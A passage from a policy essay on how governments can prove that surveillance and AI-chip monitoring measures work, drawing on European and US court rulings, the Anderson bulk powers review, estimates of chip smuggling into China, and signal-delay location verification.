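The Court dealt with this in two short paragraphs. In paragraph 49 it held that the records were a valuable tool because they gave prosecutors "additional opportunities to shed light on serious crime", and that retention was therefore appropriate for its purpose. In paragraph 50 it accepted that avoidance limited what the directive could achieve, but held that this did not make it inappropriate. The Court cited no figures on how often the records had helped. Its main support elsewhere in the judgment was a 2002 conclusion by EU justice ministers, reached more than three years before the directive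 existed.

The directive failed the next test because the European Court of Justice held that it went further than was strictly necessary. It covered practically the entire European population, including people with no connection to crime, and made no exception for lawyers or others bound by professional secrecy. It did not require officials to get approval from a court or an independent body before they looked at the records. It gave no objective criteria for how long companies should keep each kind of data, its security rules were too weak, and it let companies store the data outside the EU. The Court declared the whole directive invalid, although it had not found that retention was ineffective.

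Under paragraph 50, a government that monitors AI chips would not have to prove that its scheme caught every smuggler or hidden training run, because a measure can contribute to its aim even if some people escape it. But this applies only to suitability, and evasion still matters when a court compares the scheme with milder ones or weighs its benefit against the intrusion.

If a register covers 1,000 companies and 10 of them are breaking the rules, it holds the records of 99 lawful companies for every violator. If eight of the violators then move to hardware that the register does not cover, the ratio rises to 495 to 1. The scheme may still be suitable on the Court's reasoning, but it can now find at most two violators instead of ten, and the lawful companies have given up just as much. An honest case for the register would have to use the ratio of 495 to 1.

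A later case on national retention laws, *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), gave effectiveness a larger role. According to the EDPS, the Court's adviser urged national judges to look beyond "mere utility" and check rigorously that no other measure, or combination of measures, would be as effective. The Court held that governments could require targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people covered to serious crime, at least indirectly. It gave the example of an area with a high risk of such crime. The US monthly reports on chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries resemble this kind of targeting. Under the Court's reasoning, the government would need evidence that diversion was more likely in those countries.

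The test still applies when private companies keep the records. According to *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, an article addressed partly to American policymakers, the *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment refutes the idea that privacy is safer simply because companies store the data. The same point would apply if cloud companies were required to keep files on their customers for the government.

### American checkpoints and the value of two arrests

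The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police normally need some suspicion about a particular person. Courts make exceptions for a few kinds of search that cover everyone, and in those cases they consider how well the search works.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) concerned roadside checks for drunk drivers. Michigan had carried out one operation, which delayed 126 vehicles by an average of 25 seconds each, or less than an hour in total. It led to two arrests, a rate of about 1.6 per cent.

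According to Punch and Jurists' summary of *Michigan Dept. of State Police v. Sitz*, the test weighs the importance of the public interest and how far the checkpoint stops advance it against the intrusion on the people stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Michigan appeals court's ruling against the checkpoints and held them lawful.

Two arrests are weak evidence of effect. If the 126 drivers were a random sample, the true arrest rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to 6 per cent. The figure also doesn't show what the same officers would have achieved on patrol. Justice John Paul Stevens made this point in dissent with larger numbers from Maryland, where police had stopped 41,000 drivers at 125 checkpoints and made 143 arrests, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. He thought it inconceivable that conventional policing would not have done better.

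The majority left this comparison to politically accountable officials rather than judges. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the choice among reasonable methods belonged to those officials, who knew what their limited resources allowed. He did want some data, and he distinguished the case from an earlier one about random stops in which there had been none. So under the American test, judges ask whether a measure has produced some result, and largely do not ask whether a milder one would have produced as much.

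Blade (1991), in *Fourth Amendment*, argued that the Court had understated the checkpoints' effect by undervaluing deterrence. Arrest counts leave out people who stayed sober or took a taxi because they expected a checkpoint. This criticism is fair, but a claim of deterrence needs its own evidence, such as a fall in drunk driving where police advertise checkpoints. Otherwise officials could call checkpoints effective however many arrests they produced, because they could attribute a low count to deterrence.

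A high arrest rate also does not guarantee that a search is lawful. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, even though about 9 per cent of stops had ended in an arrest.

### Two judges and the same NSA evidence

In December 2013, two federal district judges ruled on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records within 11 days of each other. The government gave both the same three examples of success: the New York subway plot, the Kansas City investigation and the case of David Headley.

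In *Klayman v. Obama*, Judge Richard Leon held that the collection was probably an unreasonable search. The government had argued that it needed the database to identify unknown terrorists faster than other methods could, but Leon found no case in which speed had made a difference. In Headley's case, for example, the FBI had apparently used the records only after his arrest. Leon added that the government could have asked to show him classified evidence in private but had chosen not to. He ordered the government to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records, but suspended the order while it appealed.

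Judge William Pauley reached the opposite result in *ACLU v. Clapper*. He wrote that the effectiveness of bulk collection "cannot be seriously disputed" and cited the three examples in support. His constitutional ruling relied instead on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that people have no protected privacy interest in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Because he found that the collection was not a search, he did not have to decide whether it was reasonable.

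Leon handled the evidence better because he tested the particular advantage the government claimed. Pauley accepted that the records had contributed to investigations but did not ask what would have happened without them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review, published a month later, came much closer to Leon's view of all three cases.

For compute monitoring, Pauley's legal reasoning may matter more than his view of the evidence. Cloud customers, like phone customers, hand information to a company. If a court applied the 1979 rule to their billing records, it might never consider whether collecting them did any good. That outcome is uncertain because in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to detailed records of where a mobile phone had been.

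The table arranges the authorities from the least demanding to the most demanding.

| What the government must show | Authority | Evidence that met the standard, or would meet it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chance of achieving the aim | Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, as an entry condition | A plausible account of how the measure would help | Advice |
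| Additional opportunities for investigators | European Court of Justice, on suitability | Reasoning about the use of the data, without figures | Binding |
| Some measured result | U.S. Supreme Court in *Sitz* | Two arrests among 126 vehicles | Binding |
| A contribution to real investigations | Judge Pauley in *ACLU v. Clapper* | Three examples chosen by the government | Appeals court later overturned the ruling on other grounds |
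| The particular advantage claimed | Judge Leon in *Klayman v. Obama* | Cases in which speed changed the outcome | Order suspended during the appeal |
| A real and material gain in security | 9/11 Commission | Results from a power in use | Advice |
| An essential contribution that no milder measure could match | EDPS | Verifiable facts about the measure and its alternatives | Advice |

Advisory bodies set the most demanding standards, so a court could uphold a monitoring scheme on evidence that an expert reviewer would find inadequate. An official who wants to know whether the scheme is justified, not just lawful, should use the lower half of the table.

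### Whether broader intrusion should need stronger proof

When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the NSA's collection of telephone records, it applied a standard that requires stronger proof of effectiveness for greater intrusions.

The argument for requiring stronger proof for more intrusive measures rests on the harm done by mistakes. Suppose a measure causes a loss of privacy C whether or not it works, and brings a benefit B only if it works. If p is the probability that it works, the expected benefit is p × B. The measure is worthwhile only if this exceeds C, so p must be greater than C/B. If B is 100 units, a simple count of each customer's chip-hours that causes a loss of 5 units needs a probability above 5 per cent. Taps on network cables that cause a loss of 60 units need a probability above 60 per cent.

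Nobody can measure privacy in such units, but whatever the numbers, a greater intrusion for the same benefit requires more confidence that the measure will work. A fixed standard would either block cheap and harmless measures or allow very intrusive ones on weak evidence.

Under the same formula, a government could weaken the standard by claiming a greater danger. If officials say the danger is a hundred times greater, B rises to 10,000 and the taps need a probability of only 0.6 per cent. Brand made a similar argument for the telephone records, and the size of a disaster can in principle count, even though it is hard to prove an effect on rare ones. Requiring evidence for B as well would guard against this. The EDPS asks for proof that the problem is concrete, and the European Court of Justice held that even the fight against terrorism could not by itself make mass retention necessary.

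The law only partly supports a sliding standard, under which more serious intrusions require stronger proof of effect. The EDPS applies a higher threshold of effectiveness to sensitive data, such as health records and political opinions. In *Sitz*, the weak evidence was easier to accept because the stops were so short. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court announced a strict review in paragraph 48 because the interference was so serious, but it applied that strictness to the directive's scope and safeguards, without requiring more proof of effect. In paragraph 49, it accepted that retention was useful without asking for any supporting data.

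It is also hard in practice to decide which of two measures is more intrusive. A register of every large chip user covers many companies but records little about each, while a network tap at one data centre affects a single company but could expose its most valuable secrets. A sliding standard needs to account for both how many people or companies a measure affects and how much it reveals about each. It should also apply to related measures as a group. Otherwise an agency could introduce identity checks, usage reports and location records one at a time, each supported by only the modest evidence required for a modest intrusion, and end up with a system that it could never have justified as a whole.

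A government with weak evidence can also reduce the intrusion until the evidence is enough to justify it. The EDPS quick guide (2020) suggests collecting less data, adding independent oversight or setting an expiry date when a measure is not proportionate. If an agency could show only a modest effect from a register of chip users, it might still justify one that covered fewer users and kept their records for less time.

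### Whether courts can judge effect

Rehnquist's argument in *Sitz* is a serious objection to any demanding standard. Judges do not run police forces or export agencies. They see one case at a time, usually with evidence the parties have selected, and voters cannot remove federal judges who choose the wrong method. In compute monitoring cases, judges are also poorly placed to estimate how many training runs a power meter would miss.

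But much of judging effect requires no technical expertise. Leon could notice that the FBI had consulted the records after an arrest without understanding signals intelligence, and the EDPS could see without experience of policing that a count of all crimes was no evidence about terrorism. Judges routinely ask whether evidence supports a party's claim. They can do the same for a monitoring scheme by asking whether the agency has compared it with existing checks and whether its figures come from actual violators or only from a laboratory.

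It is harder to judge whether a technical estimate is correct, such as whether a detection rate from a trial would hold against a company trying to evade detection. For that judgment, it makes sense to rely on an independent body with its own specialists and access to secret information. The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights noted growing interest in combining judicial, parliamentary and administrative oversight, and in appointing advocates to argue for the public when a court authorises surveillance. It also warned that judicial approval had become a rubber stamp in several countries.

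Deference to officials is most reasonable when they have tested several methods and the results are close, and much less reasonable when they have not collected the results, because the court would be deferring to a guess. An agency that wants judges to respect its expertise should be able to show them what it learned by applying that expertise.

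## Choosing what counts as success

Before an agency can show that compute monitoring works, it has to decide which results to count. It could count the reports it receives, the violations it detects, the interventions it makes, or the harm it prevents or delays. Officials normally have to learn of a violation before they can act on it, and act before they can prevent harm, although deterrence can prevent harm without any intervention. Reports, detections and interventions are easier to count than prevented harm, but a programme can produce many of them without preventing or delaying any harm.

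### From paperwork to prevented harm

Reports are the easiest to count. The Chip Security Act, a US bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would require exporters to report any credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. Exporters who feared a penalty for not reporting might report every late delivery. The agency could then receive 5,000 reports a year, all about lawful buyers, while the companies that supplied smugglers filed none.

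Detecting real violations is a better measure of success, but the airline screening of the 9/11 hijackers showed that a flag achieves little on its own. If location checks correctly flagged 200 servers in the wrong country and no investigator opened the files, the servers would keep running. This could easily happen in the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

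An intervention can also fail to prevent harm if the buyer finds other chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 600 a day. At that rate, seizing 5,000 chips would remove about eight days' supply. The buyer might also have a legal source. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the US decision to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. A company that replaced its seized chips with licensed ones would lose some money but might still train the same model.

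The top rung requires a definition of the harm. If the aim is to slow a hostile state's AI development, knowing where the chips are is not enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Every chip could therefore pass its location check while the work that worried the government went ahead. A more useful measure would be delay, such as how many months later a large training run started than it otherwise would have.

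The agency should choose its definition of success before it collects any data, because otherwise it can pick whichever rung looks best afterwards. The lower rungs are still worth recording because they show where a scheme breaks down. For example, an agency with many detections but few interventions needs more investigators, and collecting more data would not help it.

### How Anderson tested Britain's bulk powers

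The most thorough public example of such an assessment comes from Britain. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) examined four surveillance powers in a bill then before Parliament. David Anderson, a barrister, was the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. The powers were called "bulk" because much of the data would concern people who were not under suspicion. They were for three intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mainly within the UK; MI6, which works abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

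Anderson first settled what would count as a benefit. The government's list of purposes was inconsistent, so he asked the agencies to agree on a classification. They divided their work into identifying a threat, understanding it and acting on it. He then asked whether a power had contributed significantly at any of these stages. He did not require it to have produced the result alone, because investigators nearly always combine several sources.

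He put the agencies to "strict proof", even where earlier reviewers with access to secret material had endorsed a power. His team studied about 60 cases, checked many of them against intelligence reports written at the time, and questioned some 85 officials. The agencies had chosen the cases, so he also asked for internal papers, including any that weakened their argument. They handed these over without redactions, and one GCHQ document described shortcomings in some of its hacking techniques.

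Anderson held that an existing power would fail the test of necessity if the agencies could not show that anyone had ever used it successfully. A few successes would not be enough, because a reviewer also had to consider failures, the power's overall contribution, and whether less intrusive methods would have done as well.

Anderson asked the last question case by case. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ used bulk interception to locate the hostages within 72 hours, and then learned that their lives were in immediate danger. A warrant for particular communications was not practical there, and Anderson concluded that without the bulk power, at least one hostage would very probably have died before a rescue. Campaigners had suggested that the agencies could find a suspect's new phone through bank records. He replied that this would take much longer and might not reveal the phone at all.

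| Power | Main evidence | Anderson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception: GCHQ collects and filters communications, mainly foreign ones | 13 case studies; nearly half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used the data | Vital |
| Bulk acquisition: MI5 and GCHQ obtain records of communications, but not their content, from phone and internet companies | 25 MI5 case studies; about 5 per cent of GCHQ's reports used the data | Crucial in several fields, including counter-terrorism |
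| Bulk personal datasets: the agencies hold databases mostly about people of no interest to them | 34 case summaries; daily use | Case "evident" |
| Bulk equipment interference: GCHQ would hack devices without knowing in advance which belonged to suspects | No use so far; two cases under a narrower power and several hypothetical ones | A distinct case, not yet proven |

For the first three powers, this evidence is much stronger than what the NSA offered for its telephone records, but it mostly covers successes. The agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed, and nobody counted unsuccessful searches of the personal datasets. According to Anderson, the alternatives were often slower, but MI5 told him it was difficult or impossible to say how much extra time or money they would have taken.

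Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, objects that the review found an operational case for the powers without testing whether they were necessary. The objection is partly right. Anderson did compare the powers with milder alternatives, which is the core of the necessity stage. But the government had excluded proportionality from his task, and he avoided the word "necessary" because readers might think it covered proportionality too. Liberty also complains that requiring security clearance limited the choice of reviewers, particularly to people with ties to the state.

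The fourth verdict matters most for compute monitoring, because many of the proposed measures are also untried. Anderson's rule about existing powers could not apply to a power that nobody had used. He relied instead on two operations in Syria under the narrower power, GCHQ papers about the spread of encryption, and invented examples that he acknowledged were artificial. This evidence supports a claim that the power could work. It is fair to call a new measure "not yet proven", but the agency should have a deadline for proving that it works. Anderson's only recommendation, a panel of independent technologists to advise on how changing technology affected such powers, set no deadline.

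### Why the American finding did not settle the British case

Campaigners against the British powers had cited the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 finding. Anderson accepted the finding, but denied that it applied to bulk acquisition, the closest British equivalent. British records could cover emails and texts as well as calls, and could include locations. The NSA could use its database only to trace a suspect number's contacts, while British analysts could use theirs more widely. American officials had also told *The Washington Post* that the NSA was collecting only 20 to 30 per cent of US call data, so low coverage may partly explain why the programme found so little.

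Anderson also compared how often the agencies used the data. The NSA ran searches starting from about 300 phone numbers in 2012, while MI5 made 20,042 applications for bulk records in 2015. This is the weakest of his distinctions, and weaker evidence than the 25 case studies, because MI5 could have made 20,000 useless requests. Anderson himself wrote that use does not directly prove value.

The reviews disagree partly because they measured success differently. The Board gave most weight to whether the records changed the outcome of an investigation. Anderson also counted early contributions, such as a case in which the records quickly showed that a known hoaxer was behind a threat. By his measure, the five American cases in which records helped rule out a US link would probably have counted as successes. Reviewers of compute monitoring could likewise reach opposite verdicts on the same results,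 which is another reason to agree on the measure first.

### Working out what a chip check added

A reviewer applying the Board's case-by-case test to location checks should compare them with company tips, trade records and any milder measures the government could have used. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters story that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. These trackers affect far fewer lawful buyers than a compulsory check on every chip would.

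Suppose compulsory checks expose 40 diversions in a year. If investigators already had good tips about 18 of them, and hidden trackers would have exposed another 10 in time, the checks were needed to expose the other 12. "In time" also needs a definition. A tracker that revealed a diversion three weeks later would be an adequate substitute if the chips were still in a warehouse, but not if they had already reached the buyer.

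Anderson and the Board could only judge past cases, but an export agency could run an experiment. It could assign two teams to a random sample of cases, give one team all the evidence and the other everything except the location data, and compare what they found. The first team would still act on all the evidence, so the experiment would not let any smuggler escape. The second team would have to work without learning what the first was doing.

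### The insurance argument

Rachel Brand defended the telephone records as a form of insurance, arguing that a safeguard against a rare disaster may be worth having even if it has never caught anything. A smoke alarm is not a waste of money just because a family has never had a fire. Records also can't be collected after the event, as a 2015 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Anderson quotes, points out about bulk surveillance. If a dangerous AI model appeared and nobody knew who had trained it, investigators would want to know who had controlled enough chips to do so over the previous year. A government without records might not find out quickly enough.

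Suppose such a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would do 10,000 units of harm, and a register of chip users would prevent it half the time. The register's expected benefit is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.5, or 50 units a year. It would be worthwhile if its expense and the loss of privacy together came to less than that, even though there is an 89 per cent chance that it would have nothing to prevent in its first 12 years.

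The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the register works half the time. If it would prevent only one disaster in 500, the benefit falls to 0.2 units a year, and knowing that the disaster is rare doesn't help us tell which figure is right. An agency that relies on the insurance argument can be excused for having no past successes, but it still needs to test its system, as the owner of a smoke alarm can by pressing the test button. It must also show that no milder measure would provide similar protection.

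### How much a quiet record proves

An absence of events proves little on its own, whether supporters of a monitoring scheme cite the lack of disasters since it began or critics cite its failure to catch anything. If an event has probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of n periods in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

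| Quiet years | Upper bound on the yearly risk, from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43% | 35% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Twelve years without an event are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 25 per cent. Counting them as 144 months does not lower this limit much, because a risk of about 2 per cent a month comes to much the same over a year. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every event. If only half of hidden training runs were discovered, twelve years without a discovery would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 44 per cent.

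The critics face the same limit, since seven years without a decisive case could not rule out that the NSA's telephone records would be decisive once a decade. Those years do count against the claim that the programme was decisive once a year on average. If it had been, with cases arising at random times, the chance of seven years without one would have been less than one in a thousand.

Chip smuggling is common enough that a scheme's failure to detect any is much more informative. In the formula, n can count violations instead of periods, each one a chance for the scheme to catch someone. If 300 separate diversions took place within a scheme's coverage and it flagged none, its detection rate is probably below 1 per cent. The insurance argument doesn't apply to that result, because the diversions were not rare.

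### What would show deterrence

An agency could test whether location checks deter smugglers by introducing the checks for some chip models or countries before others, ideally in random order, and comparing how smuggling changed in each group. It would need a measure of smuggling that did not come from the checks themselves. It would also have to look for smuggling that shifted from one group to the other. If diversions fell from 100 to 60 in the group with checks but rose from 100 to 120 in the other, the total would have fallen by only 20, and smugglers may have moved some of their business to the chips or countries without checks.

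Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that location checks would raise smugglers' costs and could deter some of them, but that "exactly how much is unknowable". He said that researchers know only about detected smuggling, and that the hidden share could be 50 per cent or 90 per cent. If officials detected 10,000 smuggled chips in a year, the true total would be 20,000 if half were hidden and 100,000 if 90 per cent were. If detections fell to 8,000 the next year, after checks began, officials could not tell whether smugglers had given up or had become better at hiding. The checks would also expose more of the remaining smuggling, so detections might rise even as smuggling fell.

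It is fair to call the exact size of the deterrent effect "unknowable," especially if a government introduces checks for every chip at once. Introducing them in stages would allow a comparison that might show whether smuggling fell and roughly by how much. Without that comparison, an agency should not claim any particular amount of deterrence.

### Evidence that can stand in for rare events

An agency that cannot wait for real disasters can create test cases. In a planted test, an independent tester stages an authorised violation, such as sending chips to a site other than the one declared, and records whether the system flags it. The staff who run the system must not know which cases are tests. By the rule of three, a system that catches all of 30 planted cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10 per cent. It would have to catch all of 60 to lower that limit to 5 per cent.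 The tester should also include unusual but lawful shipments to measure the false-alarm rate.

Planted tests may make a system look more effective than it is, because a tester has less money at stake than a smuggler and may try less hard. The agency should therefore let outsiders design the tests, and should change them as smugglers change their methods. Success at catching simple false declarations would be weak evidence that the system could catch a well-funded buyer with help from inside a data centre.

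Drills test the higher rungs of the ladder. One drill could start with a flagged shipment and measure how long the warning takes to reach an official who can stop the delivery. If that takes six weeks and shipments usually arrive in two, better detection alone will not prevent any deliveries. Another drill could test the insurance argument by giving two teams the same simulated emergency. One team would search a register of chip users, while the other would send urgent legal requests to cloud companies. The difference in their times and answers would be direct evidence of what the register adds.

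Independent measurements of evasion can show what a system misses in real use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China and names undetected smuggling as one of its main uncertainties. But an agency can estimate its detection rate without knowing the total amount of smuggling. If journalists uncovered 12 smuggling schemes without using the agency's data, and the agency's checks had already flagged three, the estimated detection rate would be 25 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. It could be lower still if the schemes that journalists find are also the easiest for the agency to detect.

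## Measuring chip smuggling and what location checks would catch

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, so it is hard to say what share any check would catch. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. These figures cover only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

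### Two estimates of a hidden trade

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain, and someone in China has to buy it. Epoch AI therefore estimated the trade twice, once from the supply side and once from the buyers' side.

On the supply side, it listed the diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that appear in US indictments and press investigations. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s because many of the chips were faster than the H100. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power.

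In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly state only that servers worth $510 million reached China, all within a few weeks in spring 2025. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security institute BISI, dates the arrests to 19 March 2026. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are not necessarily in China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the list.

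Epoch AI then assumed that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate, and scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent. It based the median partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The supply-side estimate came to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

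The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers, 38 to 150 for 2024, by yearly sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each. It also assumed that about a fifth of the trade bypassed these sellers. This gave an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

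The market-based method came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) relied on press reports from six news outlets, among other evidence. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 processors per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

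| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The single-year medians do not add up exactly to the totals because each estimate includes a small chance of a very high figure. When distributions are skewed this way, the median of their sum is usually higher than the sum of their medians. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology.

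Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. It could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips or its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. An agency that mixed these units, comparing last year's number of chips with this year's number of H100-equivalents, could report that smuggling had risen by 40 per cent when it had not changed.

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took its range of sellers from CNAS, and five of the smuggling cases appear on both the supply side and the market side of Epoch AI's study. If the journalists who reported on the smuggling overstated it, every estimate would be too high.

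According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap lends some support to press reports of large-scale smuggling.

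Investigators who document individual transactions find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. At the other extreme, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be 750,000 to a million chips if each chip and its cooling use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts. The documented shipments prove that the trade exists, but estimating its total size requires a model, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how much of the trade remains hidden.

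### What the hidden share does to the total

Most of Epoch AI's range comes from uncertainty about the hidden share of the trade, which Feldgoise said could be 50 or 90 per cent. Epoch AI assumes that the Super Micro diversion was between half and all of the alleged amount, and that the Megaspeed diversion was between zero and 50,000 chips. Taking the middle of both ranges, adding the smaller cases and reducing the total by 20 per cent gives about 153,000 known H100-equivalents.

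| Assumed share of diverted chips detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

These totals nearly match the supply-side range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so almost all the uncertainty on that side comes from one assumed figure. Epoch AI based that figure partly on tax evasion and fraud because nobody has measured it for chips.

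An agency trying to show that location checks had doubled the detection rate would therefore have no reliable starting figure. It would also need a stricter definition of detection. Epoch AI counts a chip as detected even if the case came to light long after the chip reached its buyer, so a detection rate of 25 per cent does not mean that enforcement stopped a quarter of the chips. Epoch AI also points out that catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

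The size of the trade also shows how much enforcement would have to improve. CNAS (2023) thought that smuggling should ideally stay well below what one AI laboratory needs, at tens or hundreds of chips a year, but forecast that smugglers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands if they tried. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips. Reducing that to 1,000 would mean stopping more than 99 per cent of the trade.

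### How signal delay locates a chip

US officials currently use trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers to look for diverted chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

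The leading proposal estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

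The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that this method is harder to fake than GPS and, though much less precise, still precise enough for export controls. The institute estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that anyone who interferes with the signal can only delay the reply, which would make the chip look farther away. That argument assumes that the reply comes from the right chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to compromise the chip's identity.

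A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is elsewhere, because a busy network also causes delay. No reply is weaker evidence still, because the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, switched off, or in a secure data centre with no outside connection.

Suppose a scheme covers a million chips, smugglers divert 10,000 of them, and all 10,000 stop replying to location checks. If 2 per cent of the other chips also fail to reply, for lawful reasons, investigators will see 29,800 unresponsive chips, of which about a third have been diverted. If that share is 10 per cent, only about one unresponsive chip in 11 has been diverted. Investigators could narrow the search by looking for groups, since 800 chips from one buyer that all stop replying in the same week are more suspicious than 800 scattered failures.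 They would still have to visit the site, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, proposes on-site audits for data centres that are offline.

Any location-check scheme that starts now would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates have already been smuggled, because their owners have no reason to install the software.

### What CSET compared and what it simulated

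Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a comparison of the options in October 2026. They considered physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS and signal delay. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

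Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. CSET recommends that the government at first let companies use any qualifying method.

The record of physical inspections is less reassuring than that result. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, yet the chips are on Epoch AI's list, which leaves out attempts known to have failed. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. These two cases do not give a failure rate, because the total number of inspections is unknown, but they suggest that a determined seller can defeat a method that is secure in principle.

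CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two qualifying methods, signal delay and physical inspections. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. CSET concluded that signal delay was more cost-effective, despite what Feldgoise calls "serious limitations", and that inspections were a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

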